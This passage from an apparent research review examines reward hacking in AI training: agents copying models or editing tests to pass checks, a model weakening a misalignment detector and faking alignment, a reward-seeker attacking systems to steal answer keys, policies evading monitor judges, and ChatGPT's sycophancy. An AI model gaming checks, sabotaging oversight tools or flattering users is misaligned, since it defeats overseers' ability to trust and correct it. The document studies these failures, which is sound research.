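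In one task, the agent had to speed up a script that trains a model and still produce almost the same trained model. An agent can cheat by copying the finished model instead of training it. METR saw OpenAI's o3 cheat in nearly every attempt, and in a small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in all ten attempts. Telling it not to copy didn't help, nor did longer and clearer instructions. Adding a threat of disqualification for cheating cut the count to three in ten. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop, but this was one of several prompts the author tried. When the author rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, the cheating returned.

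*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes cheating easier to measure by altering tests so that they contradict the written description of the task. For instance, the description may imply an answer of 2 while the test requires 3. Code that passes must violate the description, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. The researchers compared four prompts on short programming problems. All four included instructions to follow the description and leave the tests alone. The loosest also included an instruction to pass all the tests, while the strictest included one to stop and explain if a test was flawed.

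GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time even under the second-loosest prompt, which left out the request to pass the tests. Under the loosest prompt, which included that request, cheating could be a reasonable response to contradictory orders.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on data sets with planted shortcuts. In one task, each row came from a source, such as a user or device, and the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up a source's earlier values instead of learning to predict new ones. This raised its score on the public test but failed on a hidden test with new sources. Half of the prompts asked only for a high score, and the other half added a rule against such shortcuts. The table gives cheating rates in per cent.

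| Test | Model | Looser prompt, or no rule | Stricter prompt, or rule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, short problems | GPT-5 | 92 | 1 |
| ImpossibleBench, short problems | o3 | over 85 | 33 |
| ImpossibleBench, larger projects | GPT-5 | 66 | 54 |
| ImpossibleBench, larger projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | 50 |
| BAITBENCH | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| BAITBENCH | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
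| BAITBENCH | Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| BAITBENCH | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| BAITBENCH | GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| BAITBENCH | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| BAITBENCH | Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |

On average, the BAITBENCH rule lowered cheating only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading, because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. When the prompt asks only for a high score, looking up a familiar user is arguably legitimate, so the rates with the rule are better evidence that agents disregard intent. In the runs that two judges agreed were cheating, six of the seven agents showed at least 88 per cent of the time that they had noticed the problem, so ignorance does not explain these rates.

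ImpossibleBench's strictest prompt may have worked well on short problems because it gave the model a way to finish without cheating. On the larger projects, Zhong and colleagues added an option to flag the task for a human and stop. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

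Other 2026 studies also found that instructions reduce cheating without eliminating it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in text games and found that five models cheated less when told to follow the rules and still less when explicitly told not to hack, though none of the average rates fell to zero. In Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner's *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), prohibitions and an option to give up both reduced cheating substantially but did not end it.

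Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The models cheated 32 to 170 per cent more often after training, and the increase was much larger in coding than elsewhere. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, reaches a similar diagnosis from tests in which the agents could not obtain the answer. Nearly every model still looked for it, mostly on the hardest problems, and Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments that leaked answers. If that is right, an instruction given after training has to counteract behaviour that training rewarded.

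Developers can give the instruction during training instead. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on coding problems with exploitable tests, using prompts that ranged from requesting cheating to forbidding it. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. The objective was still M alone, so an answer that broke the instruction and passed the tests earned full reward.

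### Permission to cheat

Forbidding something while rewarding it may also teach a model to disregard what people want. Anthropic examined this in its November 2025 study of reward hacking, in which safety training on chat prompts left a model misbehaving as an agent. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how the researchers gave a model hints about exploiting its tests and trained it in real programming environments. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

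The researchers then varied the prompt used in training. Strict warnings against cheating led to far more of this wider misbehaviour, and permission to cheat led to far less. They attribute the drop to the model no longer linking cheating to deception and sabotage when it has permission. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the model does in response to a given prompt, so rewarding cheating when the prompt forbids it strengthens disobedience. If the prompt allows cheating, the same answer is consistent with doing as the user asked.

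Permission therefore doesn't correct M. The model still learns to cheat, and the developer tries to keep that behavior from generalizing. According to The Decoder, Anthropic uses the method when training Claude, as a backstop for cheating it fails to detect.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, then checked for misconduct in unrelated situations, such as whether a trading assistant would frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned. In other runs, the prompt included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", and these models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

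They also tried to give permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended it in debate, but this stated attitude was a poor guide to what cheating would teach it. After it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had received no permission, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

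Replications differ on how well permission works. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Jose and Stastny report that this replication found no measurable benefit from permission in the models tested. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used a prompt that hinted at the loophole during training. Two small models cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time with the hint and almost never once the researchers removed it.

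Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on examples of bad behaviour, such as obvious lies, together with a prompt that made the behaviour acceptable. The models did well in standard tests but misbehaved when given a prompt that resembled the training prompt, even one with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning. Most of these experiments trained models to imitate examples, and reinforcement learning may produce less of this behaviour.

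The advice for training is therefore almost the opposite of the advice for use. A strict prompt usually reduces cheating in a finished model, but during training it can make the wider effects worse if the tests still reward cheating.

### A judge that penalises cheating

A developer can change the reward by adding a secondary term S that scores sincere effort. General harmlessness training did not stop reward tampering in Denison and colleagues' experiment, so S should check for cheating directly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested judges that do this while training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medium and hard programming problems whose tests had a loophole the model could find for itself. The researchers ran each version ten times.

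The real judges included a much larger language model and a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. The researchers simulated the other judges by taking the true label of each answer, honest or cheating, and flipping some labels at random to give an accuracy of 90, 70 or 50 per cent.

The simulated judges with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy matched or beat real judges that had been at least as accurate before training. This held both for preventing cheating and for how well the model solved problems afterwards. With a simple penalty from a real judge, the model still learned to cheat in most runs. The real judges became less accurate as the model was trained against them.

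Wong and colleagues calculate that with a simulated judge of 90 per cent accuracy, cheating earns an expected reward of 0.8 and trying to solve the problem earns about 1.25. An answer got 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the model solved about 35 per cent of the problems. A penalty of 3 points for every flagged answer reproduces both figures:

- cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, and
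- trying: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

The last term is the reward lost to false alarms, because the judge also flags one honest attempt in ten. An honest attempt earns more than cheating when a is above 1 − s/2, where a is the judge's accuracy and s is the share of problems the model can solve. With s at 0.35, the judge must be more than 82.5 per cent accurate. At 70 per cent, cheating would earn 1.4 and an honest attempt only 0.65, so the simulated judge with that accuracy compares well mainly because the real ones did so badly.

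The difficulty of the problems matters as much as the accuracy of the judge. With a 90 per cent accurate judge, cheating earns more reward than honest attempts once the model can solve fewer than a fifth of the problems. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that adding easier problems to training reduced cheating, with or without a judge. Roth and colleagues likewise found more cheating in harder versions of most games.

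A larger penalty can make up for a less accurate judge if the judge's accuracy stays fixed. At 70 per cent accuracy, a penalty of 5 points would reduce the reward for cheating to 0 and leave 0.05 for trying. But with real judges, Wong and colleagues found that stronger or more frequent penalties could suppress cheating but also made the model more likely to learn to evade the judge. A higher λ gives S more influence and also puts it under more optimisation pressure.

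### Random error and exploitable error

Suppose a judge misses one cheating answer in ten. If the misses are random, every way of cheating earns an average of 0.8, so the model gains nothing by switching between them. Now suppose the misses are all answers of one type. Cheating still earns 0.8 on average at first, but this type earns 3.5 every time and all others earn 0.5, so training makes it more common. By the time it accounts for half of the cheating, the judge catches only the other half, though its standard hasn't changed, and the average reward for cheating has risen to 2.0, compared with 1.25 for trying.

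Random error in the intent term is therefore a regressional problem. Some honest answers lose points and some cheating answers keep theirs, but S still carries information about sincerity, and the remedies from the hiring example apply. A majority vote of five judges, each 70 per cent accurate with independent errors, is right about 84 per cent of the time, which is just enough for honest effort to score higher on average than cheating in the coding example.

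Voting among five judges would not help if they all miss the same type of answer. Exploitable error is an extremal problem if training moves the model towards answers that the judge scores inaccurately, as Gao and colleagues suggested for their reward models. It is an adversarial problem if the model gives those answers because it knows how the judge will score them, though the scores can look the same in both cases.

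As with the judges of story drafts, a judge's accuracy on existing answers poorly predicts how well it will work in training, so it has to be tested under that pressure. Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before scoring helped one model they tested and hurt another. They applied their lessons to two other tasks, medical advice and short biographies, and in some versions kept reward hacking no higher than it was before training.

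### Whether a policy in training is an adversary

Gao and colleagues set adversarial Goodhart aside in 2022 because they thought their models were too weak for it. Models have since become far more capable, but a policy could exploit a judge without having a goal of its own or knowing about the judge.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an optimiser can exploit an evaluator's weakness without representing it, because favouring high-scoring answers can be enough. Best-of-n selection is the clearest case, since it can return the answer that a judge most overrates even though the policy has learned nothing and has never encountered the judge. On this reading, evasion of a judge is not in itself evidence of an opponent. Wong and colleagues' results fit this reading well, since they used a small model that wrote out no reasoning before its answers.

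There is evidence that larger models know they are cheating and that they have a separate goal. The models METR tested knew that users did not want them to cheat, and most of the BAITBENCH agents noticed the shortcuts they used. This alone doesn't make them adversaries, because a model may recognise a shortcut and take it out of habit. But OpenAI also describes reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Versions of several leading models saved during training reason explicitly about what the grader will reward.

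In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used large-scale reinforcement learning to train an Anthropic model in 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks.

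This model meets both conditions for an adversary. The reward created its motive, as in the cobra story. The researchers found no sign that the model sought reward beyond the current task or tried to preserve itself, so it does not match Garrabrant's picture of an AI system that behaves well until it has the power to pursue its own plans.

A policy that only drifts towards high scores has to come across an exploitable answer first, so frequent checks can catch the change early. A model that reasons about its grader may find a weakness on its first attempt, even in a judge it has never encountered, and may behave differently when nobody seems to be grading. Qi, Wright and colleagues' model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, and ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign of a problem.

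## ChatGPT's added reward signals: flattery in 2025 and goblins in 2026

Developers of commercial chatbots combine many reward signals and often add new ones. OpenAI has described two occasions when an added signal changed ChatGPT in ways the company didn't want. One signal rewarded answers that users liked, and ChatGPT began to flatter people. The other rewarded a playful style, and ChatGPT began to mention goblins. Both signals were secondary terms because they rewarded something the existing signals missed, though neither was an ethics term.

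### The update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April, it began to restore an earlier version, a process that took about a day.

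OpenAI already trained its models on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The company called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights or compare versions trained with and without each change. Some outside support comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. It also reports that the restored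 version, from late March, was itself sycophantic, so the primary signal had been only partly effective before the April update.

### How small additions can outweigh a primary signal

Suppose a model can give either a frank or a flattering answer, and the primary signal scores the frank answer 1 point higher. A developer then makes three changes, each favouring the flattering answer by 0.4 points. The frank answer still has the higher total after two changes, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points after the third.

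Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how such a gap affects a trained model. In their idealised version of training with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reward, and β is the optimisation pressure, which rises as the penalty weakens. If 20 per cent of the original answers were flattering and β is 5, the three changes have these effects:

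| Changes made | Lead of the frank answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| One | 0.6 | 1.2% |
| Two | 0.2 | 8.4% |
| Three | −0.2 | 40.5% |

A developer who tests each change separately finds flattery at 1.2 per cent, far below the original 20 per cent. Making all three changes together doubles the original rate to 40 per cent. OpenAI's real rewards are unknown, but a sum of this kind would explain how changes that each looked harmless could do harm when combined.

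Shapira and colleagues also prove that under weak pressure, the change in an unwanted behaviour is roughly β times the covariance between that behaviour and the reward among the original answers. Covariances add, so with C = M + λS, flattery increases if

λ × Cov(flattery, S) > −Cov(flattery, M).

The left side is how strongly the new term rewards flattery, and the right side is how strongly the old one discourages it. S can improve answers in most other respects and still make the left side larger than the right. Thumbs ratings probably carried useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also give a thumbs-up to answers that please them, and making an answer more pleasing does not make it more correct. That part of the failure is causal Goodhart, as with answer length.

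Meta ran a controlled test of a similar addition. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They added a third reward, the predicted chance that a user would respond with a heart emoji, at a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In live trials, heart reactions rose by 9.7 per cent at a weight of 0.1 and by 28 per cent at 0.3. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions, while helpfulness fell further at 0.3. In that version, helpfulness still had a weight of 0.7, but its share of the total had dropped from 70 to 54 per cent.

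The heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions across ten earlier models that had not trained on it. However, the predictor sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom give refusals a heart. Filtering its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract this, much as OpenAI had relied on its primary signal. Too much training on hearts also produced models that kept ending their answers with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often left a heart when they closed a conversation warmly, so farewells correlated with hearts in the data.

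### Why the reviews did not stop it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally showed good results. None of the offline evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give different versions of a model to different users and compare the results. Engineers had made many candidates for the April update, and they tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Users preferred the winning version and were more likely to return to it daily. But these tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to earn. OpenAI therefore optimised for users' approval both in training and in choosing which version to release.

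A larger trial of the same kind would probably have favoured the same version. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. People who received validating advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, but they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it.

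The people who tested the model by talking to it came closest to catching the problem. Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone discussed its sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI released the update anyway because results from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements looked good, and let some users try new versions early. For GPT-5, it also changed the objective. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the developers scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI thus responded to the fault in one secondary term by adding another that targeted sycophancy.

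On an offline test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. The results from real conversations are more convincing because the offline prompts resembled those used in training. As of October 2026, Wu and colleagues had found few comparable measurements of the newest models, so it is harder to tell whether the improvement has lasted.

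### A reward for playfulness

In its first response to the flattery, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised users a choice of default personalities. It later added one called "Nerdy", and used a system prompt to tell the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also trained its models to adopt this personality by rewarding the style.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52 per cent. The habit did not look alarming until it grew again with GPT-5.4. The company then found that responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response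 without that personality.

Investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare the model's responses to the same tasks during training. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined, the Nerdy reward scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than responses without them. This percentage does not measure how much higher the scores were.

A playful writer might use creature metaphors, among many other things, but adding one doesn't make an explanation wittier. The failure is causal Goodhart, like the stock reassurance in Anthropic's early assistants. It may not take many examples to create such a preference. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), an early study of text generators, found that even a few training examples with a spurious pattern can lead a learned reward to score that pattern highly.

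Repetition made the problem worse. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" can be charming, so a judge who scored each such answer highly might have been right each time. But a score for one answer cannot reflect how many goblins the user has already seen in other answers.

### From one personality to the rest

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins also rose without that prompt, and by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 1 to 3 per 100 Nerdy responses, they might have risen from 1 to about 3 per 10,000 other responses. The same network produces both kinds of response, so training that changes one can change the other.

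Later training could reinforce the habit. OpenAI reuses some of its models' responses in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. If those examples include rewarded responses that mention goblins, the model learns to mention goblins even where no reward favours them. OpenAI found many examples that mention goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

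This account is again OpenAI's own reconstruction. The company did not report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test. Something else in training could have made goblins more common everywhere, but the reward is the most likely source because it scored responses that mentioned them higher.

A separate experiment supports the general mechanism. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models that were rewarded for choosing option A while training on mathematics questions. Several also chose A more often on general-knowledge questions outside the training set. When the researchers corrected the reward, some models quickly lost the habit and others kept part of it.

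OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that OpenAI used the prompt to tell the model twice not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction limits these mentions without retraining the model. OpenAI also published a command that removes it for users who want the goblins back.

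Filtering out specific words may also leave the underlying preference in place. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* suggests that a model prevented from using one rewarded expression might find others that are harder to notice. The blog post *The goblins are the paperclips* argues that people noticed this case only because anyone can search for a noun. A shift in formatting, or in how often a model uses its tools, would be less conspicuous. The post concludes that such cases are probably much more common than the visible ones, which is plausible but hard to establish from one example.

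### What carries over to an intent term

An intent term that is summed with other rewards can lose its influence, as OpenAI's primary signal did. Suppose a coding agent's reward includes a penalty for insincere work, and the developer later adds rewards for speed and for users' approval. If both favour shortcuts, cheating can start to earn more total reward than honest work, even though λ and the judge's accuracy have not changed. Testing each new reward separately would not be enough, as the example with three changes shows.

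An intent judge could also come to reward phrases that honest agents often use, such as descriptions of what they checked and admissions of what they could not finish. The agent could then learn to write these phrases whether or not it did the work. Developers would find this harder to spot than goblins, because the same sentence can be accurate in one answer and false in another. But they can often check the sentence against a log of what the agent did, while no comparable record could settle whether an answer was suitably nerdy.

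The bias toward pleasing answers in thumbs ratings carries over less directly to a judge that looks for altered tests, because that task doesn't depend on whether an answer is pleasing. The judge could still favor pleasing answers if its own training relied on people's approval.

Developers wanted nerdiness from only one personality, but they want sincerity everywhere, so it can be useful for sincerity to spread beyond the setting where it was trained. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction to OpenAI's usual mixture. This model did better than a model with equal training compute on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on these traits only in conversations about health also improved behaviour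 in other areas.

This result is more encouraging than that of Denison and colleagues' experiment, in which harmlessness training did not prevent reward tampering. The traits in OpenAI's data were closer to the behaviour under test, which may explain part of the difference. The benefit seems to depend on the model and the data. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main findings with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for those models, and that the newer ones had less room to improve.

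## Correctness plus a second reward: why a composite objective is a new proxy

OpenAI added thumbs ratings and a reward for playfulness to supply something its other signals missed, and the model learned to exploit both during training. Similar trouble can arise with any secondary term, because the composite C = M + λS is itself a measured quantity. If C scores behaviour A above behaviour B, but B serves the goal G better, then switching from B to A raises C and lowers G, just as it could when the designer optimised M alone. The designer avoids this only if C never ranks two behaviours in the opposite order from G.

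This is correct, but it leaves open whether C is any worse than M, and how likely training is to find such a switch.

### A second term in a three-room house

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot earns points only for the attic, it scores higher by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but the owner prefers the reverse.

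Now let M be the attic, and add the bedroom as S with λ = 1. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, no change in its choice can raise C while lowering G. The robot may still ignore the kitchen, which earns nothing. So a secondary term can remove the problem completely, even though the composite leaves out a third of the goal.

However, this protection works only when λ is exactly 1. At 0.9, the attic alone earns 1 point while the bedroom and kitchen together earn 0.9, so the old problem returns. At 1.1, the bedroom alone earns more than the attic and kitchen together.

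Even that fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. It averages 0.9 points on C and 1.9 on G. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every day, C rises to 1 and G falls to 1.

### What the theorems require

Skalse and colleagues prove that this last failure is general. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning the set includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same value, they rank the policies in the set identically.

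The proof relies on a policy's value being a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy reaches that situation and takes that action, with later visits discounted. If C and G do not increase in the same direction in the space of these frequencies, some small step raises one and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result by comparing the gradients of the two values.

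Considering only policies that already score well on C, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help, because each set still contains an open set.

C must match the relative sizes of the gaps between responses on G, as well as their order. Suppose a chatbot has three possible responses to a prompt, worth 0, 1 and 2 on G, and C scores them 0, 1 and 3. C puts the responses in the right order. But a policy that always gives the middle response gets 1 on both measures, while one that gives the best response 45 per cent of the time and the worst 55 per cent of the time gets 1.35 on C and only 0.9 on G. The secondary term S therefore has to supply exactly what M lacks, at exactly the right weight.

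A more encouraging companion theorem applies when the designer considers only a finite set of policies. For any G, there is then a proxy that ranks some of them differently from G, is not constant, and is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to the original statement by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, the frequencies always lie on a line, and a proxy can only agree with G, reverse it or score the two equally.

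The cleaning robot without randomness is an example of this theorem. But the proof constructs the safe proxy by starting from G and adjusting it until two policies tie, so it doesn't help a designer who can't write G down. The first theorem is also more relevant to language models, because training adjusts their probabilities continuously.

### Effort on qualities that nobody scores

Unlike the theorems, an older model from economics shows which part of G will suffer. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Pay that depends on the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so a fixed salary can be better than a bonus.

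Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. An agent divides limited effort among several qualities, and the evaluation scores only some of them. Training has given the agent part of the designer's priorities, and the rest of its behaviour follows the scores. They prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unscored quality, and usually puts in less.

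Suppose an agent has nine hours to divide among accuracy, clarity and safety, and the quality it achieves on each is the square root of the hours it spends on it. All three count equally in G, and the agent weights the scores and G itself equally.

| Qualities with a score | Hours on accuracy | Hours on clarity | Hours on safety | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.90 |
| Accuracy and clarity | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5.00 |
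| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |

Adding a score for clarity helps clarity and raises G slightly. Safety, which still has no score, gets even less attention than before.

Adding a second score does not always raise G. Suppose safety counts twice as much as accuracy or clarity. When only accuracy has a score, the agent spends 4 hours on accuracy, 1 on clarity and 4 on safety, and G is 7.00. Adding a score for clarity changes this to 3 hours each, and G falls to 6.93. The new term measures something the designer wants, without error, but it makes the result worse because it takes effort away from safety, which matters more. The choice of which quality to add therefore matters, and Wang and Huang recommend covering the ones most at risk.

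They allow that some effort serves several qualities at once. Careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, so scoring one partly protects the other.

Wang and Huang are more pessimistic about agents that use tools. Five tools form 10 pairs and twenty form 190, and if a fixed share of pairs can each fail in a distinct way, the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. An evaluation budget that grows more slowly will cover a shrinking share of them. Wang and Huang argue that a single score for the whole task would not avoid this, because one number carries too little information. But that argument would also rule out G, which is a single number in their model. An agent scored accurately on G would have no reason to neglect anything, so the difficulty is in measuring G rather than in using a single score.

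### Features left out of the objective

In the nine-hour example, the agent still cares a little about safety for its own sake. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers an optimiser that pursues only its objective. Its example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. G is the sum of the four. The squares of the attributes can total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention.

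Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, so G is 16. The designer then optimises revenue plus engagement. At first this helps, because both are scarce, and G reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. The optimiser continues past that point until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the others are at zero, and G falls to 14.1.

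If the designer adds diversity to the objective, the three scored attributes end at 5.77 each and well-being, which is still omitted, ends at zero. G is then 17.3, which is above its starting value, whereas optimizing M alone leaves G below that value.

The floor at zero limits the damage here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed objective that omits even one attribute eventually makes the designer worse off by an arbitrarily large amount, if that attribute can fall far enough. The main condition is that gains in the other attributes can't make up for an unlimited loss in one.

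### A sum that leaves nothing out

These failures all occur because the objective leaves something out. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) shows that a sum of rewards can also fail when it includes everything that matters. The paper's model has a primary reward, such as for a correct answer, and an auxiliary reward, such as for a short one. Each reward is 1 or 0, and the policy chooses between two ways of responding.

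One way is to answer briefly, which always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary one with probability η. The other is to work on the task, which earns both rewards with probability η and otherwise earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ. In the table, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9, and the true value is assumed to be 0.9 times the primary reward plus 0.1 times the auxiliary one.

| Way of responding | Chance of a correct answer | Chance of a short answer | Sum of rewards | True value |
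|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer briefly | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Work on the task | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The sum favours the brief answer because the policy can be sure of earning the reward for brevity but not the reward for correctness. Li and colleagues prove that whenever η and ρ are below 1, the average update in GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, eventually leads the policy to answer briefly every time. The result holds from any starting point and under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning either one.

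In this model, C favours working on the task whenever λ, the weight on brevity, is below ρ, and at λ = 1/9 C is proportional to the true value. But GRPO doesn't use the rewards directly. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose none of eight responses to a hard prompt is correct, and two are short. With λ at 1, the short responses get rewards of 1 and the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each short response has an adjusted score of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73. With λ at 0.1, the rewards, their average and their standard deviation are all a tenth as large, so the adjusted score is still 1.73. So on problems the model can't yet solve, it learns to be brief just as fast whatever the weight.

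### Correctness plus brevity in practice

Li and colleagues tested this by training Qwen models on difficult mathematics problems. The primary reward was for a correct final answer. In one setting, they added an auxiliary reward for using fewer than 200 tokens. In the other, they added one for answering with a negative number. Only about 5 per cent of the problems had a negative correct answer, so this reward imitated a flaw in an automatic grader.

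The table gives pass@4, the share of new problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct. The constraint raised the weight on the auxiliary reward when fewer than half of the responses earned it, and lowered the weight otherwise.

| Objective | Qwen3-4B, brevity | Mean tokens | Qwen3-4B, negative answers | Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | Qwen3-1.7B, negative answers |
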